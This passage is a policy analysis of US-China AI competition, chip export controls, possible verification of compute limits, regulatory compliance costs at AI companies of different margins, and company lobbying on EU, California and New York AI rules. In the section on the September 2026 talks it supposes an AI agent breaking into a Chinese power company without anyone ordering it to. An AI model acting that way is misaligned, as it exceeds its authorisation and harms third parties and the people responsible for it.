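The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI development by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls do not require China's consent, so an American government that wanted to slow its own companies could use the controls to preserve some of their lead.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States relaxed its controls and exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that these companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent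 says* (2026).

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts their value at $10 billion. At Scher's price of $200,000 to $300,000 for eight H100s, that sum would buy roughly 270,000 to 400,000 of them, or three to five times Horinger's capacity. This is a rough conversion of a figure from a commentary, but it suggests that the smuggling is large enough to matter. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* reports that Huang told the Senate in December he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that the company had broken no trade laws.

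Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted this remote access. As of December, it was too early to tell how well the rule worked.

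Enforcing the rule will be difficult if cloud companies don't know who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs a way to check customers' identities, because without one it can't know how Chinese companies use the computing they rent. This uncertainty also affects every estimate of the gap between the countries.

Smuggling components for Huawei's own chips would help China less. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, mainly because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory.

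Export controls strain diplomatic relations, because a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own and little reason to trust the seller. Belfield proposes using access to chips as a reward instead. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified that it regulated frontier training properly. When he wrote in 2024, this access might have been a strong incentive for China. China has since ordered few H200s, which suggests that it would now demand better chips or other concessions.

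### What China restricts

China already regulates AI heavily, but its main rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

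If Heron's developer were Chinese, these measures would therefore let it train Heron and use it to design a successor without an assessment, though it would need one before launching a Chinese chatbot. Like the Western laws that take effect at release, the measures don't cover internal use. Belfield pointed out that a draft for a Chinese AI law used training compute as a threshold for extra scrutiny, so Chinese lawyers have at least considered rules based on the model.

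In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not serving foreign customers through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

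These controls would not slow Chinese research, but they show that Beijing will restrict its own companies when it sees a strategic reason. That counts against the idea that China would never accept limits on AI. At the UN in September, however, both China and the United States declined to support a call by more than 20 national leaders for binding safety measures on advanced AI.

Some Chinese analysts doubt American motives as much as Goldstein doubts Chinese ones. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) links Anthropic's proposal to the company's plans to sell shares, and notes that it released two new models five days later. Like Goldstein, the paper argues that a pause would need both countries to take part. It adds that the Pentagon had arranged for eight American technology companies to supply AI to its classified networks, where outsiders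 would struggle to monitor it.

China has given no sign that it would stop first or follow an American pause out of goodwill. As of December 2026, neither government had tested whether China would accept a verified agreement.

### The talks of September and November 2026

President Xi visited the United States in late September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), called it artificial intelligence throughout.

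The incident channel could be useful even if both countries kept racing. Suppose an AI agent running on Heron broke into a Chinese power company without anyone ordering it to. The American government could tell Beijing the break-in was an accident and help stop it, much as a hotline lets nuclear powers explain a false alarm. But Berkowitz noted that the governments had not said which incidents they would report or how much they would disclose. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

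Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), said more generally that the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

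The military pledge would restrict how both countries use AI but leave them free to build any model. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the pledge, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The talks are modest evidence that the two governments can agree about AI, but not that they will agree to slow its development.

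Some American politicians wanted more. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What inspectors could verify

Inspection can change the payoffs in the original game, even if neither country fears a catastrophe. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability *q*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country caught cheating gets 2 instead of 4, so the expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 2*q*. If *q* is above one half, this is less than the 3 that each country gets from mutual restraint.

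The honest country also needs to trust its rival less. If *q* is 0.8, a country that restricts while its rival cheats can expect a payoff of 1.8 instead of 1, and it should restrict if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do the same. In practice, this depends on which kinds of cheating inspectors could catch 80% of the time.

They could find a very large data centre. Scher says that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat they could remove, which gave a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. Water vapour over one building and signs of turning fans in the images suggested that the site was operating.

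They were much less certain about the computing power inside Horinger, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They relied partly on Huawei's own documents and estimates of its chip sales. A satellite image also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' requests.

Continuations proposes capping the gigawatts of new data centres, a limit that suits this kind of evidence. Countries would declare their sites, inspectors would visit them, and an agency would keep accounts of chips as the International Atomic Energy Agency does of nuclear material. But Horinger has only roughly 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has about 1,200, using the figure of 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). At those rates, an equal cap would allow China less than half as much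 computing as the United States, so China might insist on a higher one.

New chips are also fairly easy to count. Scher estimated in 2025 that about three factories made the processors for nearly all AI chips, and inspectors could track everything that left them. Counting them becomes harder as Huawei expands, because inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories in China too. They would also have to find the chips that smugglers had already moved.

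To discover what declared chips are doing, inspectors would need methods that researchers are still developing:

- **Checking for busy chips.** An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that answers late may be working on an undeclared training run. Belfield favours this approach because the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.
- **Repeating a sample.** The owner hands over records of its work, and the inspector reruns a small part elsewhere to see whether the results match.
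- **Limiting the connections.** Officials restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips, which makes a large training run impractical but hardly affects customers.
- **Using the chips themselves.** The hardware reports what it is running. Scher considers this the ideal solution, but the chips would belong to a government with the means to tamper with them.

A rough calculation for Kestrel, the 400-billion-parameter model, shows why limiting connections might work. In a large training run, separate groups of chips process different text and regularly exchange updates to the model. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange is about 800 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second link would take nearly two hours to carry that, so 100,000 exchanges would take about 20 years. An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes and would pass over the same link almost instantly.

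The method depends on how companies train models, though. If researchers found a way to make one exchange do the work of 500, the delay would fall from 20 years to about two weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to keep up with the research that the agreement was meant to limit.

Limits on automated AI research are the hardest to verify. When Heron designs an experiment for its own developer, its chips do the same sort of work as when it writes software for a customer. Small experiments need few chips, and a new training method can be written down in a few pages. Inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers, but they might still have well under a 50% chance of detecting a violation. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore control very large training runs much more reliably than the automated research that worried the employees who signed the letter.

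Another problem is how long it would take to develop verification and negotiate an agreement. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's own warning that nuclear verification took decades to build, and Fudan's analysts add that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. This favours starting with limits that inspectors can already check, such as the location and size of large data centres, and leaving limits that are harder to check until verification methods improve.

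### Does slower adoption cost more than slower research?

The objection that restrictions would hand China the lead usually concerns who has the best model, but a country can also compete by putting ordinary models to better use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a chip shortage and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that an American survey found China strong in physical AI, which companies use in robots and manufacturing.

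Suppose an American model raises the output of each company that adopts it by 10%, and an older Chinese model raises it by 8%. If companies producing 30% of American output adopt the American model, American output rises by 3%. If companies producing 50% of Chinese output adopt the Chinese model, Chinese output rises by 4%. A law that discouraged American companies from using AI could then reduce American output more than falling a few months behind in developing the most advanced models would.

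This supports the argument by Ball and Ramakrishnan that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules on a handful of developers. The strength of that argument depends on which uses the law covers. Colorado's statute, for example, covers hiring software but not AI used to control factory robots or discover materials. Slower adoption of hiring software would probably have little effect on the balance of power with China, but a use-based law that covered industry and science as strictly could have a large effect.

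Use-based rules also treat foreign and domestic companies more equally. A Chinese company that sells a hiring tool in the EU will have the same duties as a European vendor, whereas an American limit on training does not bind a developer in Hangzhou. The EU's rules may put a European employer at a disadvantage against one in China, but they don't give a Chinese vendor an advantage over its rivals in the European market.

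For military power, having the best model may matter more than wide adoption. A few hundred specialists with an exceptional hacking model could do great damage even if no businesses in their country used AI. The best model may also matter more if AI can recursively improve itself, since a single company could pull ahead by using its model for AI research. People who expect either danger can reasonably think that limits on research would hurt a country's competitiveness more than limits on use. People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, have reason to think the opposite.

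Restrictions on release can instead drive customers away. If the American government delayed Heron's release by six months, its developer would keep its technical lead, but foreign businesses might build their products on Chinese open-weight models and stay with them. Hugging Face suggests that cheaper and more efficient Chinese models could put China at the centre of the world's AI industry. A short, predictable review would limit the loss of customers, and the developer could still sell its previous model while it waited.

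## What rules cost companies with different profit margins

Heron's developer would lose some foreign customers under a six-month review, while a rule on hiring decisions would add a cost for the vendor each time an employer used its tool. How easily a company can afford either rule depends on how much of each sale it keeps and how much it has to spend before it sells anything.

### Gross margin and operating margin

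Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If the vendor charges an employer $100 and pays $60 for the computing that ranks the applicants, its gross margin is 40%. Operating margin is the share left after the company also pays for its other staff, marketing, offices and research.

Companies usually count training as a research expense, so it lowers operating margin but not gross margin. Training Heron costs the same however many people use it, while each extra request needs more computing. Gross margin therefore shows whether another customer brings in more than they cost to serve, but not whether the company will earn back what it spent on Heron.

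OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the difference. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) used press reports to estimate OpenAI's finances from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. They wrote the paper for Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4 billion |
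| Gross profit | $2 billion, a margin of about 30% |
| Staff, marketing and administration, without research | $1.7 billion |
| Research in the four months before GPT-5's release | $5 billion |

OpenAI roughly broke even on running its models, but its gross profit covered less than half of the $5 billion it spent on research over four months. The four-month period is somewhat arbitrary, since earlier research also contributed to GPT-5 and some of the $5 billion will help later models.

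Companies also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a direct cost. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some start-ups record part of their computing costs as marketing, which raises the gross margin without changing the overall loss. According to figures that Sevilla and colleagues collected, OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent about $8.8 billion on computing for users, which gives a gross margin of 33%. Only about $4.5 billion of that spending was for paying users. If OpenAI counted the rest as marketing, its gross margin would be about 66%.

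### Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) explains that the annual accounts are audited but the results for the first nine months of 2026 are not. The figures for OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and has built on other companies' models, come from press reports.

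| Company | Period | Margin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | Gross: about 40% | Company forecast from December 2025, reported by the press |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Adjusted operating: 10% | October prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | Adjusted operating: 15%; operating: −3% | Amended prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Gross: 33% | Press report |
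| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | Adjusted operating: −109% | Press report of investor documents |
| Cursor | November 2025–January 2026 | Gross: −23% | Press report |

"Adjusted" margins leave out employees' pay in shares and, at Anthropic, charitable donations. Anthropic's adjusted profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Without the adjustments, it made an operating loss of $693 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The adjusted margin rose to 19% in the second quarter, then fell to 15% in the third, largely because Anthropic rented expensive computing at short notice (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

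Anthropic's accounts give only a rough idea of its gross margin in 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion and spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.863 billion, which leaves 42% of revenue. The same calculation for the first half leaves 45%, based on the $8.945 billion of spending reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Some of this computing was for research, so the gross margin was probably higher, unless Anthropic had other large direct costs, such as fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

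The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, below the company's forecast of 46%. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, grew to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

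Cursor spent $123 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue in the quarter ending in January. The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin had since turned positive.

### Costs that grow with sales, and costs that do not

Suppose a deployment rule requires companies to keep records, explain decisions and handle appeals, and complying costs $5 for every $100 of revenue. A company with a low gross margin would lose a much larger share of its gross profit than a company with a high one.

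| | 80% gross margin | 40% gross margin | 20% gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on $100 of revenue | $80 | $40 | $20 |
| Share lost if the rule costs $5 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Share lost if the rule adds 10% to direct costs | 2.5% | 15% | 40% |

The last row is closer to a rule that requires a second AI model to check every answer. Such a rule costs more for companies that already spend heavily on computing, so it widens the gap between high and low margins. A company in Cursor's position in January would have had a gross loss of $23 on each $100 of sales, and the rule would have increased that loss to about $35.

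A development rule can instead impose a cost that barely depends on sales. If testing, security and an outside audit cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. At a gross margin of 40%, the smaller company would lose half its gross profit.

The deployment rule, which costs 5% of sales, is cheaper than the $10 million of tests only for companies with less than $200 million of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, 5% of Anthropic's revenue was about $850 million, a third of its adjusted operating profit. Even if the tests cost a company of that size ten times as much, or $100 million, they would be much cheaper than the deployment rule.

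These calculations assume that the company bears the whole cost. If every vendor of hiring tools has to pay an extra 5%, all of them can raise their prices, and employers will pay much of the increase. A fixed cost is harder for a small vendor to pass on, because a competitor with ten times as many customers pays a tenth as much per customer and can charge less.

### The figures that European industry groups cite

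Most of the compliance costs quoted in the European debate come from a few studies. In March 2026, dozens of trade associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which asked legislators to reduce and postpone duties under the AI Act. They wrote that compliance could cost a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system up to €319,000 initially and then up to €150,000 a year. They also cited an initial cost of €600,000, or 30–40% of such a company's profit.

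The associations took the €319,000 from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the first draft of the Act. The Commission relied on a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The study estimated that a new quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and documenting products, would cost roughly €193,000 to €330,000. A company that already had one would avoid most of this cost.

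The €600,000 comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The association represents AI companies, and the institute belongs to a venture-capital firm, so both have an interest in lighter rules. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the higher figure allows for:

- compliance staff, at about €100,000 a year;
- certification by an outside body, at more than €200,000;
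- 10–20% of managers' time, spent on technical standards.

Not every company would have these costs. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so it would not need the outside certificate. The salaries recur every year, so it is odd to include them in an initial cost.

The percentage of profit depends even more on which company is chosen. If €600,000 is 30–40% of annual profit, the company earns €1.5–2 million. For a company that earns €200,000, the same bill would be three times its annual profit. Most of the €600,000 is a one-off payment. Spreading the €600,000 over five years and adding the full €150,000 each year gives an annual cost of €270,000, or about 14–18% of the larger company's profit.

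In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that a high-risk system could cost a small company up to €400,000 and reduce its profit by 40%. Researchers at CEPS objected that the estimate assumed a company with no quality management system, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk.

The critics are right that these are costs for a company starting from nothing, not averages. The associations have a better argument, which is that the rules overlap with older laws. Makers of medical devices and machinery already have to show under those laws that their products are safe, and a second assessment can delay a sale even if the company has all the paperwork. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so none of the estimates comes from observing companies under them.

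### What a delayed release costs

For a frontier developer, the delay a rule causes can matter more than the cost of complying, because the developer has to earn most of a model's extra profit before a competitor releases something better. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only about four months, and Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

Suppose Heron would bring in $500 million of gross profit a month, compared with $300 million from the developer's older model. After four months a rival will release Osprey, and Heron will then earn no more than the older model would have.

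| Heron's release | Gross profit over the four months | Lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| On time | $2.0 billion | – |
| One month late | $1.8 billion | $200 million |
| Three months late | $1.4 billion | $600 million |

A one-month delay costs the developer $200 million of the $800 million that Heron would have added, and a three-month delay costs it $600 million. The loss would be larger if customers who left during the delay never came back. But if Osprey had to wait as long, Heron would still lead for four months, and the developer would lose much less. So a frontier developer should care a great deal about whether a review has a deadline and whether its rivals face the same one.

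A delay is also expensive because the developer must keep paying for its chips. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare it to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. If Anthropic had lost 10% of its third-quarter revenue while all its costs stayed the same, its adjusted operating profit would have fallen by two-thirds. That is an upper estimate, because the company could have rented less short-term computing or used the idle chips for research.

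Judging by OpenAI's finances, however, AI companies could profit from a long pause that binds every developer. OpenAI earned gross profit of about $500 million a month while GPT-5 was its main model, so it would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion it spent on research beforehand. If a pause had kept better models from replacing GPT-5, it might have had those ten months. It could also have cut its research budget, which Sevilla and colleagues put at about $15 billion in 2025, more than the company's revenue.

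There are good reasons to doubt that they would. Several companies with equally good models might compete on price instead. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Developers of open-weight models outside the agreement could catch up. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, according to Sacra. It needs fast-growing sales to pay for that, and shareholders who buy at the expected valuation of nearly $2 trillion will be counting on growth.

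Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as describing a company that plans to profit from recursive self-improvement and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Going by the arithmetic, a business would take this position if it loses heavily when it delays alone and much less when its rivals delay too. But a company worried only about safety might take the same position if it thought a less careful rival would overtake it.

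### Which rules each kind of company should prefer

If companies cared only about profit, their margins and products would suggest these preferences. Companies may also have other aims, and some belong in more than one row.

| Company | Tests before release | Duties on businesses that use AI | A limit on everyone's large training runs | A ban on publishing powerful models' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
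| Frontier developer selling access | Accept, if quick and equal for rivals | Oppose | Divided | Support |
| Application builder | Accept, if the price of models stays low | Oppose strongly | Mild opposition | Oppose |
| Chip maker | Little interest | Mild opposition | Oppose strongly | Oppose |
| Cloud provider | Little interest | Oppose | Oppose | Divided |
| Open-weight developer | Oppose | Prefer to the other rules | Oppose, if near the threshold | Oppose strongly |

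Duties on a frontier developer's customers can also reduce the developer's revenue. According to Sacra, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, so Anthropic loses sales if a law leads employers to send fewer CVs to Claude. Duties to police customers could be expensive too. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue over those nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Cutting them all off would cost far more than a $10 million audit, though it would free some computing capacity for other customers.

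A cost on every sale most threatens application builders with thin margins. They should want the law to regulate the model developer instead, as long as the developer does not pass the cost on through higher prices. They can protect themselves against higher prices by switching models. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra. A rule that left only two or three model suppliers would weaken companies like these, even if it placed no duty on them.

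Chip makers sell to whoever trains or runs a model, so they have little reason to care who passes a safety test. A limit on training would directly cut their orders, as export controls do. They are likely to favour open-weight models, which give many more organisations a reason to buy chips. A rule that required a second model to check every answer could even increase their sales.

Cloud providers also earn money from both training and use. Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If training were paused, cloud providers' contracts would protect them for a while. Tully calculates that 70% by value of the $630 billion of computing agreements in Anthropic's October prospectus are non-cancellable. A ban on publishing weights could bring cloud providers customers who would otherwise run models on their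 own machines, but it would also end the business of hosting new open-weight models. Google is the hardest to classify, because it rents computing to Anthropic, owns part of it, resells its models and competes with it.

The open-weight developer has trouble with any cost that comes before release, such as testing, because other companies can sell access to its model without having paid that cost. The American company Fireworks, for example, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 to its own customers. Duties to monitor users or withdraw the model are worse still, because the developer can't carry them out however high its profit margin, while rules on how the model is used fall mostly on others.

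These predictions are most reliable where one effect is much larger than the others, as with a chip maker and a limit on training. They are least reliable for a frontier developer facing a shared pause, because the result depends on how rivals set prices and what investors believe.

### When a large company gains from a costly rule

A rule can raise a company's profit if it costs competitors more. Suppose ten small developers each have annual revenue of $50 million and an annual operating profit of $7.5 million. A law then requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on tests and audits. Each small developer now loses $2.5 million a year, so all ten close.

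Their customers had been spending $500 million a year. If Heron's developer wins half of that business at a gross margin of 40%, it gains $100 million a year in gross profit and spends $10 million on compliance. It would be $90 million a year better off even if the tests did not improve safety.

The result holds only if the law covers small companies. Under a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53, Heron's developer would pay and the ten small companies would not, which would give the small companies a slight advantage. The gain also disappears if customers move to a free open-weight model from abroad, or if the small companies merge and share the cost of the tests.

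Even when all the conditions hold, the gain may be too small to determine what the developer wants. A $90 million benefit is less than half of what the developer would lose if the same law delayed Heron by a month. A large developer looking for an advantage over small rivals should therefore favour duties that cost money but take little time, such as audits, over a licence that could delay its next release.

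## What companies have lobbied for, and how far margins explain it

Gross margin does not seem to determine what an AI company lobbies for. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to frontier models and had fairly close gross margins in 2025. But OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing political networks, and the two companies took different sides on California's first frontier AI bill.

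### Delaying the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until companies had technical standards to follow, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery. Standards turn a general duty, such as suitable accuracy, into steps an engineer can carry out, and the law presumes that a company following them meets its requirements.

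Industry groups agreed on a delay but wanted different versions of it, as Niestadt records:

- CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, wanted the two final deadlines to become fixed dates. It also asked for six more months to start marking AI-generated content.
- Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place.
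- SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted both standards and official guidance before any rule applied.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) asked for the same fixed dates as CCIA Europe, set in a separate law that the EU could pass quickly. The association expected several standards to arrive only in late 2026 or 2027, and said companies usually need at least another 12 months to build them into products. Many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

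Small companies that answered the Commission's consultation mostly asked for guidance and simpler procedures instead of changes to the law. This fits the economics of a fixed cost, since a clear standard can reduce what a small vendor pays, while a postponement only delays it.

Profit margins on AI explain little about who led the campaign. The associations behind the joint statement of March 2026 represented makers of cars, medical equipment, machinery, trains and medicines, as well as software companies. Most manufacturers don't sell access to AI, so the cost of computing hardly affects their margins. They mainly complained that AI rules overlapped with older product laws, and they wanted regulators to handle AI through those laws instead.

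Consumer and rights groups objected. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, campaigners and trade unions asked it to stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, opposed the delay and argued that the changes went far beyond the "targeted modification" the Commission had described. Campaigners also wanted to keep the duty to register systems on the high-risk list that their providers consider harmless. Without a register, a vendor could wrongly decide that its hiring tool was exempt, and regulators might never learn that the tool existed. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed removing this duty.

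In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 and August 2028, and both later adopted the change. The associations got the dates they wanted, but this is weak evidence of their influence, because the Commission had already proposed those dates as limits and the standards were late regardless of the lobbying.

The direct savings were also modest. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68–204 million. DIGITALEUROPE puts the yearly cost of complying with all regulation in the EU at around €500 billion, so even the higher figure is about 0.04% of one year's total. The association said it also wanted the delay to give legislators time to reconsider the substance of the Act.

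The EU's lobbying register can't be used to work out what the campaign cost, because organisations report only their approximate annual spending on lobbying, without breaking it down by law.

### Company positions on the California and New York bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of the state. Meta objected that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with open-weight models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

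Anthropic first asked legislators to remove most of the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill that August, the company told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an account of these events, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei said he had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill anyway.

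Meta opposed the bill, as one would expect given its open-weight business. Profit explains less about the split between Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have had the same duties under the bill. OpenAI had far more users, so it may have feared more lawsuits. But Anthropic also risked enormous damages if its model contributed to a catastrophe, and it still gave the bill cautious support.

The companies disagreed less about SB 53, which replaced the duty of care with disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote in September 2025. OpenAI had instead asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements, and Meta did not endorse the bill. OpenAI and Meta both commented favourably after Newsom signed it.

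In June 2025 Amodei pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety policies and giving outside researchers early access to models, although no federal law required either (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). A disclosure law like SB 53 adds little cost for companies that already disclose, and it stops rivals from saving money by abandoning the practice. Concern for either safety or competition would therefore be enough for such a company to support the law.

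New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Industry groups fought the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. When she signed it that December, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support but also called for a federal law.

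In both states, large developers resisted rules that could stop a release or expose them to huge damages, and accepted rules that mainly required them to publish documents. This matches the prediction that frontier developers worry more about delays and open-ended liability than about the price of an audit. Small differences in gross margin explain little of this pattern.

Amodei says Anthropic then went beyond disclosure and promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also believes it played a key part in passing Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country. He made these claims about his company's influence while defending it against critics.

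### The fight over federal pre-emption

In 2025 a draft bill in the Senate would have prevented states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters argued that companies could not innovate under many different state rules. Amodei objected that AI would change too much in ten years, and that the bill could leave nobody supervising the companies. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. The Senate rejected the measure that July, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected large technology companies to keep pressing for relief from state laws.

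Complying with differing laws costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than a large one. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool must spend $40,000 on lawyers and engineers for each new state law. If twenty states pass different laws, it spends $800,000, which is 16% of revenue for a vendor with sales of $5 million. The same sum is 0.008% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion.

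The argument for a single national law is therefore strongest for rules on uses, which affect many small companies. It is weaker for rules on frontier developers, because these companies are few and rich, and their duties in California and New York are nearly the same. Yet the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier developers and leave most rules on uses alone, so the vendor would still have twenty laws to follow. Frontier developers can reply that the state laws may soon diverge, and Anthropic's campaign for stronger state laws makes that more likely.

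Some people in the technology industry reject pre-emption altogether. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, wants Congress to set minimum rules and let states add to them (Weinberg, *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*). He thinks even the three-year restriction in the Great American AI Act was too long. Anthropic took a middle position in June 2026, when it asked Congress not to block state laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

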